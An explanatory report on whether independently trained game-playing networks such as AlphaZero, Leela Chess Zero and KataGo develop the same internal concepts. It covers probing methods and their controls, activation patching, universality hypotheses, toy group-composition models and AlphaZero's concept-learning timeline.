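# Whether independently trained game networks converge on the same internal concepts

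## What would it mean for two game networks to share a concept?

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo play board games better than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi. Leela is an open-source chess engine with the same basic design, and KataGo is an open-source Go program. Each is built around a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and the network improves largely by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned without any human games.

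Interpretability researchers have found internal activity in chess-playing networks that tracks properties chess players have long had names for, such as a threat of mate. If someone trained such a network again from a different random start, would it develop the same concepts? And if it did, would that settle what the internal activity stands for? The answers depend on what counts as "the same concept" in two networks, which can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

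### From a position to a move

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces a two-part design for game programs back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores positions. For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand. AlphaZero keeps the search but gets its evaluation from a network.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess network's input as a stack of 8×8 grids. Twelve of them mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns currently stand, and others record castling rights, repetitions and move counters. The stack also includes the seven preceding positions, which brings the total to 119 grids. The board always appears from the viewpoint of the side to move.

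The input then passes through 20 residual blocks. Each block applies 3×3 filters to the board and adds the result to its input. The block's output is an 8×8×256 array, with 256 numbers for each square and 16,384 in all, which are the network's activations at that layer. Because each filter covers only a small area, the network needs several blocks to combine information from across a bishop's long diagonal.

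The last block feeds two output heads. The policy head assigns a probability to every possible move, and the value head gives the expected result of the game as a number between −1 and 1.

AlphaZero chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high policy probability or have led to good values so far, and the network evaluates the position at the end of the line. Moves that continue to lead to good values get more visits. For the first thirty half-moves of a self-play game, AlphaZero picks moves at random, favouring those with more visits. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

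Training relies on the search playing slightly better than the network does alone. The program plays itself and stores the most recent million positions. Each training step draws 4,096 of them and nudges the policy towards the search's visit counts and the value towards the actual result of the game. Every 1,000 steps, the improved weights go into the program that generates the games. McGrath and colleagues ran this loop for a million steps.

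A training run is one complete pass through this process, starting from random weights. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, including the initial weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during the run. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the Leela network they studied learned from search games that an earlier network had produced. Two networks trained this way could have unrelated starting weights and still share their training data, which would make them less independent than two AlphaZero runs.

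### Concepts, features and probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the network's input to a number. In their simplest example, the bishop pair, the function gives 1 if the side to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as the mobility score computed by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers used 93 concepts from Stockfish and wrote 116 of their own.

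A concept in this sense is something a researcher can define before any network exists. A network has features, which are single units or directions in the space of activations that respond to some property of positions. Researchers have to work out which concept a feature matches. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, interprets each feature from the board squares where it is most active, then checks the interpretation with statistical tests based on the rules of chess. Three chess players also scored how consistently features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5.

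A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen concept from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 human games, computed the concept's value for each position with ordinary code, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then fitted one weight per activation so that the weighted sum predicted the concept, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They scored the probe on positions not used in the fitting, on a scale from 0 for a probe no better than guessing to 1 for a perfect one. If the probe does well, the concept is decodable at that layer.

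Repeating the probing for every layer and many checkpoints gives a grid of scores for each concept, which McGrath and colleagues call a what-when-where plot. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes the bishop-pair plot as showing the concept most clearly in middle to late layers, very late in training. The main plots come from one AlphaZero run, and McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second run.

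### Four grades of agreement

Suppose two training runs have produced networks A and B. The claim that they share a concept could mean any of the following.

- Agreement in play: given the same positions, A and B prefer the same moves. Checking this takes only the outputs.
- Agreement in decodable concepts: a probe fitted to A and another fitted to B predict the concept about equally well, perhaps also at the same depth and stage of training.
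- Agreement in geometry: positions that lie close together in A's activations also lie close together in B's. Researchers measure this with scores of representational similarity.
- Agreement in mechanism: A and B compute corresponding intermediate results, and these cause the output in the same way. Altering the result in either network would shift its move in the same direction.

A knight fork shows how two networks can reach the same move by different computations. White has a knight on d5, Black has a king on e8 and a rook on a8, and nothing guards c7. The knight goes to c7 with check, the king has to move, and White takes the rook. Network A might contain a pattern detector that raises the probability of any safe knight move attacking king and rook together. Network B might work out the later capture on a8 and use that result to choose the first move. Both play the same move, and a probe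 for "a fork is available" could succeed on both, but erasing the information about the later capture would change the move only in B. Jenner and colleagues start from this contrast between geometric heuristics and look-ahead, and they found evidence of look-ahead on difficult puzzles in the one Leela network they examined.

The same concepts can also be decodable from two networks whose geometry differs. Suppose B's activations are an invertible linear transformation of A's, z′ = Mz. Then for any linear probe on A with weights w, a probe on B with weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same prediction for every position. But M may stretch the space so much that neighbours in A are far apart in B. If probes are penalised for the number of weights they use, their results may not match as well, since a concept held by five units in A might be spread across thousands in B. Matching geometry is only a correlation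 over a set of positions, and doesn't establish which of the shared distinctions affect the move.

Two networks can share internal concepts and still play differently, so the four do not form a strict ladder. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which the same Leela network ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Look-ahead was working in these positions, since the later moves of the winning line were decodable and tampering with them affected the output. Late layers then overrode the solution in favour of safer moves. Pushing the activations against that preference led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles. A second network with the same look-ahead and a weaker bias towards safety would pick different moves in many of these puzzles.

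### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

The input contains the whole board, so any concept that is a function of the position can in principle be computed from it before the network does any processing. For example, one can detect the bishop pair by adding up the 64 entries of the grid for the moving side's bishops and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. This linear rule on the raw input is right in practically every game people play.

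A network can't add information about the position it receives. McGrath and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: if Z₂ is computed from Z₁ alone, it can't carry more information about X than Z₁ does. Layers can lose information or rearrange it, and rearranging it can make it easier to extract with a limited method. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains as much information as the original but is useless to anyone without the key. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. So when the same concepts can be decoded from two runs, some of that agreement may come from the board they both receive and the probe the researcher chose.

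One of the three usual controls for this is to fit the same probe to the raw input, which shows how well the probe scores without any computation by the network. McGrath and colleagues did this, and counted a concept as computed by the network when the probe scored higher on the activations than on the input.

Another check is to probe an untrained network, since even random layers turn the input into many more numbers, some of which are useful by chance. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where a piece would land two half-moves after the current one, and it reached 92% on the trained Leela network but 15% on a randomly initialised copy. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) reviews a similar result for Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes recovered the contents of individual squares with error rates as low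 as about 2%, but the same probes failed on a random network.

The remaining control replaces the concept with random targets. Hewitt and Liang, working with language, gave each word a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may come from extra capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy comes from the network's representation or from memorisation.

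*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to such a control task is a lookup table, so the task hardly resembles the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially on a random network, so this accuracy reflects the activations and not only the probe.

The random-label control is also hard to carry over to chess. In language tasks, words recur between the training and test sets, but McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions and drew their random targets from a normal distribution. If every position gets its own draw, no probe can predict the draw for an unseen position, so a low held-out score is guaranteed. A closer equivalent would tie the random label to something that recurs, such as the square of the white king.

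Even a probe that passes every control may be detecting a confounder, some other property that correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that tests on held-out positions show only that any such confounder carries over to new positions.

### What interventions add

An alternative to probing a network for information is to change its activations and see whether its move changes. As Freeborn points out, this intervention supports the claim that the network's behaviour depends on the information, while a probe supports only the claim that it is present.

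Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They took a puzzle, made a corrupted version with one small change, such as an added or missing piece, and ran the network on both. Then they ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations of a single square at a single layer with those from the corrupted version. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, that square held information the network needed. They chose corruptions that barely affected a weaker network, to pick out something deeper than simple pattern matching.

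At layer 10, overwriting the square where the third half-move of the solution lands cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting whichever of the 61 less relevant squares mattered most in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the fork example, the third half-move lands on a8, where the knight takes the rook, and this experiment would distinguish network A from network B.

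In an intervention experiment, the choice of corruption and replacement value can change the conclusion even when the network and data stay the same, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning in chess, used six types of intervention. Chess concepts are also hard to change separately. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, which can't be moved out of danger without putting the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it can produce a state that no real position would cause, and the later layers may then compute nonsense. An experiment on one network also can't show how another works, so establishing that two networks share a mechanism requires matched interventions in both.

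### Which property does a feature represent?

Suppose a feature has passed these tests, and that it is active when the side to move has the bishop pair and affects the move accordingly. McGrath and colleagues' formula for this concept requires bishops on both colours, while their list of concepts describes it only as having a pair of bishops. These two properties differ when a player promotes a pawn to a second bishop on the same colour as the first. This almost never happens, and in a set of positions where it never does, the properties are co-extensive, meaning that they hold in exactly the same positions. A feature has determinate content if, among all the properties that fit its behaviour, there is a fact about which one it represents. Testing the feature on a board with two dark-squared bishops might rule out one candidate, but other properties could fit the enlarged set equally well,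 and philosophers' theories of content differ over what, if anything, would select one of them. For separately trained networks, the question is whether finding or not finding the same feature in a second run bears on whether such a fact exists.

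## What could make independently trained networks agree?

Suppose probes find the concept of the bishop pair in two AlphaZero runs that started from different random weights. Strong play may require the concept, because having two bishops helps to win games and any strong player has to keep track of them. Another possibility is that there are many ways to play well, but training favours those that involve the bishop pair. The agreement might also come from what the runs shared, such as their architecture, board input format, or the games they learned from.

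More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the game forces a concept, strong players of every design should have it. If training favours the concept, a network trained by another method could play just as well without it. If a shared setup produces the concept, networks with different setups should agree less, and networks with the same setup may already agree somewhat before training.

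### How much can a game force?

Any two networks that play a game perfectly must agree to some extent, because both have to distinguish positions that require different moves. Each block of AlphaZero's network computes its output only from the previous block's output, so a network that plays two such positions correctly must have different activations for them at every block.

But this doesn't explain why networks would learn the concept of the bishop pair. Some positions with the pair are wins and others are losses, and a program could play perfectly from a table with one entry per position, without any concept of the pair. A network can't store such a table because chess has vastly more positions than the network has weights. It has to reuse the same computations across many positions, including ones that weren't in its training data.

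To say that the game forces a concept is to say that every compact way of playing well uses that concept. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the concept is useful, because a useful concept can have substitutes. For example, a network might track how many squares each bishop controls and which colour of square the opponent can't defend, without ever combining these into "has the bishop pair".

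### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability researchers call the idea that networks converge the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image classifiers. In four different architectures, they found features that respond to curves and others that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture. A couple of low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and noted that features that seem to match might instead be highly correlated but different in important ways. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would be highly correlated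 over a set of photographs. In chess, a feature for "the king has no escape square" and a feature for "there is a threat of mate on the back rank" would also often be active together.

The proposed test is demanding. Researchers would have to characterise several features, show that the same features (and not just correlated ones) form in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. This would show agreement in mechanism, whereas most comparisons of networks measure agreement in decodable concepts or geometry.

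### The platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made a broader claim in a 2024 paper, *Position*. According to their platonic representation hypothesis, networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks supposedly come to model the world that produced them.

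This hypothesis is about the geometry of networks' representations. The course notes *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) define the terms. A network's representation f turns each input x into a list of numbers, and the kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ measures how similar the network's representations of two inputs are. Two networks align to the extent that their kernels agree over the same inputs. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the main experiment. Huh fed pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. The similarity between the two groups' representations rose steadily as the models became more powerful.

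Yao and Feucht list three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that do more tasks have fewer solutions to choose from.
- Larger networks are more likely to reach the shared solution.
- Deep networks are biased towards simple fits to the data, and the bias grows with size.

The argument from many tasks is a general version of "the game forces it", and the simplicity bias is a version of "training favours it". *When representations align* describes another way training could lead to agreement. It derives a theory of how representations change during learning, assuming that the maps into and out of the hidden layer can be any smooth functions. Under this theory, some behaviours are much the same in all sufficiently flexible networks, whatever their architecture.

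Board games are close to an ideal case for the platonic hypothesis because the reality behind the data is the rules, which are the same for every run, and the network sees the whole position. Agreement between chess networks would therefore be only weak evidence that vision and language models converge, but persistent disagreement would be some evidence against the hypothesis.

Strong models trained on the same data could also become alike by picking up that dataset's quirks, Quanta Magazine explains, so agreement between models trained on different data is better evidence. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four authors, objects that even the Wikipedia test favored agreement, because its pictures and captions carry very similar information by design. This problem is extreme in comparisons of game networks, since both networks receive the same board.

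### Does the measured convergence hold up?

Critics in 2026 focused on the similarity scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) identified two ways these scores mislead. The score that two unrelated networks would get by chance depends on the width of their layers. Researchers also often search all pairs of layers for the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two networks.

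After this correction, the reported global convergence largely disappeared, including the trend in centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that compares whole kernels. But agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the trend in CKA can vanish because of how the correction treats the maximum over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour scores and global scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

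*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that one can't assess convergence before saying which differences between two representations can be ignored. If any linear map between networks is allowed, a match can be almost guaranteed. AlphaZero's activations at one layer on n positions form a matrix A with n rows and 16,384 columns. If n is below 16,384 and the rows are linearly independent, then for every matrix B of another network's activations on those positions there is a W with AW = B. So on 10,000 positions, a linear map could fit a trained network's activations to a random network's perfectly. Only testing the map on further positions would expose this.

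Some of the agreement may not depend on learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found a mean CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones, so training had made them less alike. The paper attributes a substantial part of the similarity to shared architecture.

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, compared networks one dimension at a time and found more mixed evidence. They trained 20 copies of one vision network that differed only in their starting weights, split each layer's activations into principal components, and tested how well the other networks' activations predicted each component. Most components were nearly unpredictable, and so peculiar to one network, but a small set appeared in all 20. They found a similar pattern across 19 architectures trained on the same task, and across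 nine networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks.

Untrained networks also shared some components, which must come from the images and the architecture. Chen and Bonner could separate these from the learned ones by comparing them with human brain scans, which the components shared by trained networks matched much better. Chess has no equally obvious external benchmark, so a comparison of two trained chess networks also needs a comparison of two untrained ones.

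Even convergence that survives all of this may mean less than the term suggests. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the much weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. A later section takes up the separate question of whether agreement could determine what a feature means.

### A task with a known list of solutions

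Nobody has a list of all the ways to play good chess, so it is hard to say whether two networks have learned the same one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) avoided this problem by training small networks on a task whose solutions mathematicians understand.

The network's task is to take two elements of a finite group, a and b, and output their composition, ab. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, subject to a few rules. One example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where composing two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

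Representation theory, the relevant branch of mathematics, replaces each group element g with a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the elements. The word "representation" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of machine learning. Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which don't break down into smaller ones. The proposed algorithm uses them in three steps:

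1. Turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, which is when c = ab.

A network could add numbers on a five-hour clock using either of two representations. It could represent each number g as a rotation by 72k·g degrees, with k equal to 1 or 2, and score each candidate answer c to a + b as 2cos(72k(a + b − c)°). For 3 + 4, the right answer is 2, which scores 2 with either k. The wrong answer 3 scores 0.62 with k = 1 and −1.62 with k = 2, and these scores are swapped for the wrong answer 4. Two networks could therefore use the same algorithm and give the same answers but have different internal values. If a network's embeddings contained only the k = 1 rotation, a linear probe for the k = 2 rotation would fail,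 because the sines and cosines for k = 1 are uncorrelated with those for k = 2 over the five numbers.

Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed a network with one hidden layer trained on S₅. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 119 were used for the four-dimensional "standard" representation, seven were used for the one-dimensional "sign" representation, and two were never active. Removing the part of the activations that encoded the product in the standard representation raised the network's loss (its error on the task) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the sign part raised it only to 0.0009.

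They then trained networks on S₅ 50 times with different seeds. The sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. The researchers also trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used the same family of algorithms, which they called weak universality. The results contradicted strong universality, the claim that similar training always produces the same features and circuits.

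The variation was partly systematic, though. Networks learned the standard representation much more often than the standard-sign representation, which has the same dimension and performs better for the same total size of the weights. This is a problem both for the view that the task leads networks to the best solution and for the view that training leads them to the one with the lowest dimension.

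Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the likely reason is circuit size. By their account, the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for standard-sign. Representations that need fewer neurons appeared more often in Chughtai and colleagues' runs. So training does seem to favour simple solutions here, if simplicity is measured by the number of neurons the circuit needs.

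### Did the networks really share an algorithm?

Later work casts doubt on the finding that all the networks shared an algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues used an identical setup and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial one-dimensional case. They described neurons that respond to cosets, which are the blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger group containing it. One such block is the set of all rearrangements that send the second object to the fourth place.

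Wu and colleagues trained 100 more networks on S₅ and found that each research group had noticed something true of the neurons in all the networks they examined, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. Their combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, while the coset account alone gave no guarantee for any of them. In many of the networks where the combined account failed, they saw the circuit deviate from it, so these 100 runs may not all share one mechanism at this level of detail.

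They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account couldn't be right, and still got results in the same direction. An intervention that goes as predicted in two networks is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems.

Researchers had a similar dispute over clock arithmetic, where they had found two circuits, called the clock and the pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the clock circuit adds the two angles, while the pizza circuit averages the two points. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm. Each neuron narrows the answer down to a block of candidates, and the network picks the candidate where the blocks overlap. The same idea works with exact remainders. For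 example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how abstractly the mechanism is described. At a high enough level of abstraction, any two networks that give correct answers do the same thing. Anyone claiming that networks agree needs to choose the level in advance and state what would have counted as disagreement.

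*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network with a squared activation function, trained on every pair of group elements. It proves that, with probability one, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. For groups where the order of composition doesn't matter, such as clock arithmetic, each neuron settles on whichever representation is strongest in its random starting weights, and the rest fade exponentially fast. Every non-trivial representation is equally likely to be the one that remains.

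Whole networks can still agree when each neuron chooses its representation at random, because a network with many neurons will contain every representation in every run. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding learn all n/2 available frequencies for a clock of n hours. With more layers or a learned embedding, networks trained on the same task learn only on the order of log n frequencies, so different seeds can produce different sets.

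### How independent are the game networks?

McGrath and colleagues' two AlphaZero chess runs (2021) come closest to the design of these seed experiments. Both runs use the same architecture, 119 input grids, search and training targets. Each run generates its own games by the same procedure, and if the two programs settle on the same openings, they will train on similar positions. Agreement between the runs therefore rules out an accident of the starting weights, but few other explanations. Castling rights are also in the input, which would explain a shared feature for them.

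Leela's chess networks may not be independent, because some of them, including the one Jenner and colleagues studied, learned from another network's games. Two networks that learned from the same games may agree because both learned the patterns of play of the network that produced them, even if their architectures differ. Anyone comparing two Leela networks therefore has to check which network produced the games each one learned from. Separate papers can also draw on the same network. The findings of Jenner and colleagues and of Sandmann and colleagues, for example, come from a single training run.

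In Go, the networks' histories overlap in other ways. Leela Zero, a volunteer project separate from the chess engine, and Facebook's ELF OpenGo both set out to reproduce AlphaZero's method. David Wu, KataGo's developer, notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020) that the two programs can run each other's networks and that Leela Zero trained at various points on games from stronger ELF networks. So agreement between Leela Zero and ELF could come from shared games. KataGo used no outside games, so it shares no data with either.

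Within KataGo, networks of different sizes can share data. The main 19-day run began with a 6-block network and moved up to networks of 10, 15 and then 20 blocks. Each larger network trained alongside the smaller one, on games the smaller one had played, until it caught up and took over. These networks are good for comparing the effect of size, but they didn't learn Go independently. A later KataGo network is independent of that run only if its training began from random weights and new games.

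### What does each network receive?

KataGo's inputs matter even more for claims about concepts. For each point on the board, the network receives 18 yes-or-no values. According to David Wu, these include:

- whether the point holds a stone with one, two or three liberties, which are the empty points next to a connected group (a group with none left is captured);
- whether a ladder would capture the stone there, now and in the two preceding turns, and whether a move there would catch the opponent in one. A ladder is a chase in which each escape leads straight to another threat of capture;
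- whether the point lies in a pass-alive area, which stays safe even if its owner passes on every turn.

Ordinary code computes these nine of the 18 input values before the network receives the board. If a probe finds "this stone is caught in a ladder" in KataGo, it may be reading the input back. KataGo therefore didn't discover the ladder concept independently, and matching it to a ladder feature in another network adds little evidence of convergence. It would be more interesting to find a feature for something the input doesn't contain, such as a distant stone that would break a ladder two moves later.

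KataGo is also trained to predict more than AlphaZero is. Its training targets include which player will own each point at the end, the final score, and the opponent's next move. David Wu trained the network to predict territory, so its concept of territory need not have come from the demands of the game alone. The same is true of look-ahead, since a probe that recovers the opponent's reply from KataGo is finding something the network had to output during training.

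For Go, AlphaZero and Leela Zero both receive only the stones of each player in the current position and the seven before it, plus whose turn it is. AlphaZero uses 17 grids and Leela Zero 18, because Leela Zero marks the player to move with two grids instead of one. If both had a feature for ladders, each would have had to learn it from the stones. They would still share the basic network design and the training method.

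David Wu also trained a KataGo variant for about two days without any of the Go-specific inputs, leaving only the stones, the recent moves and the rules. He turned off two small endgame optimisations as well. The full program reached the same strength with roughly two-thirds of the training. Wu ran the variant to measure playing strength, but probing it for ladders would show whether a network of KataGo's design learns the concept without those inputs.

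The table lists what the networks in each comparison share and which explanation their agreement would count against. None of the comparisons can separate what the game requires from the biases of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train all these networks. Separating them would require strong players trained by another method, or networks that learn the same game for a purpose other than winning.

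| Comparison | Seed | Games used in training | Architecture | Inputs | Objective | What agreement would count against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AlphaZero chess runs | Different | Separate, same procedure | Same | Same | Same | An accident of the starting weights |
| Two Leela networks with different architectures, trained on one set of games | Different | Shared | Different | Same | Same | An effect of one architecture |
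| KataGo networks of different sizes from one run | Different | Shared | Same design, different size | Same | Same | An effect of network size |
| Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | Different | Partly shared | Similar, different final size | Same format | Same | Starting weights and size, but not shared games |
| KataGo with and without Go-specific inputs | Different | Separate | Same | Different | Same | The concept coming straight from the input |
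| KataGo and ELF OpenGo | Different | Separate | Related, but KataGo adds whole-board averaging | Different | KataGo has extra targets | Shared games and an identical setup, for concepts absent from KataGo's inputs and extra targets |

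## Do concepts appear at the same time and depth in different training runs?

In the one direct test so far, concepts seem to appear at the same time and depth in different training runs. McGrath and colleagues (preprint 2021, published in PNAS in November 2022) probed two AlphaZero chess runs that started from different seeds and reported that the results were highly consistent. But they compared the runs by eye, so the strength of the result depends on how they made the plots and how similar any two such plots would look anyway.

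### From probes to a timeline

With 209 concepts and 20 blocks, McGrath and colleagues had 4,180 probes to fit at each checkpoint.

For a concept with a range of values, such as mobility, fitting a probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ (w·zᵢ + b − cᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here zᵢ is the block's 16,384 activations for position i, cᵢ is the concept's true value in that position, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error, and the second penalizes the weights with strength λ. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns the weighted sum into a probability.

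The held-out score for such a concept is r²:

r² = 1 − Σᵢ (cᵢ − ĉᵢ)² / Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)²

where ĉᵢ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose the true values in four positions are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 5, every time would give squared errors of 20, so r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9.

Each score is the height of one point on a what-when-where plot. The scores for one block over the course of training show when the concept became decodable there, and the scores for one checkpoint across all blocks show where in the network it is easiest to decode. If the scores are high from the first training step, the concept was available from the board without any learning.

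Testing every checkpoint on human games makes the scores comparable, because a rise can't come from a change in the test positions. But AlphaZero's own games early in training look nothing like human games, so the early scores measure the network's activations on positions unlike those it was learning from.

The architecture also limits how early a concept can appear. Each block of AlphaZero's network has two layers of 3×3 filters, so information can travel at most two squares per block. If a bishop on a1 gives check to a king on h8, every square on the board is at least four squares from one of the two pieces, so no square's activations can reflect both before the second block. A linear probe only adds up contributions from separate squares, so it can't relate the two pieces itself. Every run with this architecture therefore has the same minimum depth for such concepts, which guarantees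 some agreement about depth.

### What AlphaZero learned, and when

The timeline begins with material, the value of the pieces each side has left. Probes are no help in dating this, because a probe can read a piece count straight off the input. McGrath and colleagues instead asked when the network's own evaluation started to depend on material. At each checkpoint, they approximated the output of the value head with a formula:

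v̂ = tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)

Each d is the difference between the two sides' counts of one type of piece (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens), and tanh maps the total to between −1 and 1. The fitted weights measure how much each piece contributes to the network's evaluation. Between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, they moved towards the values in chess textbooks, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. When the researchers used Stockfish's evaluation terms instead of piece counts, material predicted the network's evaluation early in training, while mobility and king safety became important later.

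The probe scores for many concepts rose at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through the million-step run. By then the network had already processed some 131 million positions, counting repeats.

Over much the same period, between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 steps, AlphaZero came to favour many of the standard openings that human players use. Recorded human play began with a narrow range of first moves and became more varied over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began by spreading its probabilities across many moves and later concentrated them on fewer.

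Later changes were mostly refinements. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's co-authors, examined games between different checkpoints. He judged that the network evaluated material crudely at 16,000 steps and soundly at 32,000. By 64,000 steps it was better at assessing king safety in unbalanced positions, and by 128,000 it was better at predicting which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's reading, but it fits the value formula, where king safety also comes after material.

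A probe shows when a concept becomes easy to extract, the value formula shows when the evaluation starts to track it, and the openings show when play changes. All three changed quickly within the first 60,000 steps, which suggests a real transition in this run. This doesn't show that learning the concepts caused the change in openings, since both could follow from a general improvement in evaluating positions.

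### Why some concepts fade in deeper layers

Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms are easiest to decode early in the network, and their scores fall in later blocks. The threats term gives bonuses for attacks on enemy pieces, such as a pawn attacking a knight. The imbalance term adjusts the material count for combinations of pieces, including the bishop pair.

A likely reason is that these quantities are intermediate results. Training rewards good moves and evaluations, not a separate record of which pieces attack which. Once later blocks have used the attack information to compute which captures are worth making, they can overwrite it. A block can cancel earlier activations by adding their negatives. It then sets any negative totals to zero, which can permanently destroy information.

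The information may also remain in a form that a sparse linear probe can't use, for example if later blocks spread it across many activations. The score would then fall even though a more flexible probe could still recover the concept.

A third possibility is that the network has replaced Stockfish's version of the concept with a better one. McGrath and colleagues examined positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made especially large errors, and in the examples they displayed, a queen could be captured on the next move. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the current board and leaves captures to the search, so it still counted the queen, while the prediction from AlphaZero's activations already accounted for its loss. The probe mispredicted Stockfish's score because the network contained a better estimate of who was winning. A falling probe score therefore doesn't show that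 the network has lost information.

If the threats score rises and falls at the same depths in two runs, the runs share something more specific than a general increase in decodable information. This is better evidence of similar processing than a match between two plots that only rise.

### The second run

The main results come from the run with seed 3. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a run with seed 1 and reported "remarkable consistency" between the two.

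This counts against the timeline being an accident of one set of starting weights, but it is only one replication. Even if only half of all possible runs would match the first, the second would have had an even chance of doing so. After one match, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of runs that would match is just 5%. Ten matches in ten runs compared with the first would raise that limit to 74%.

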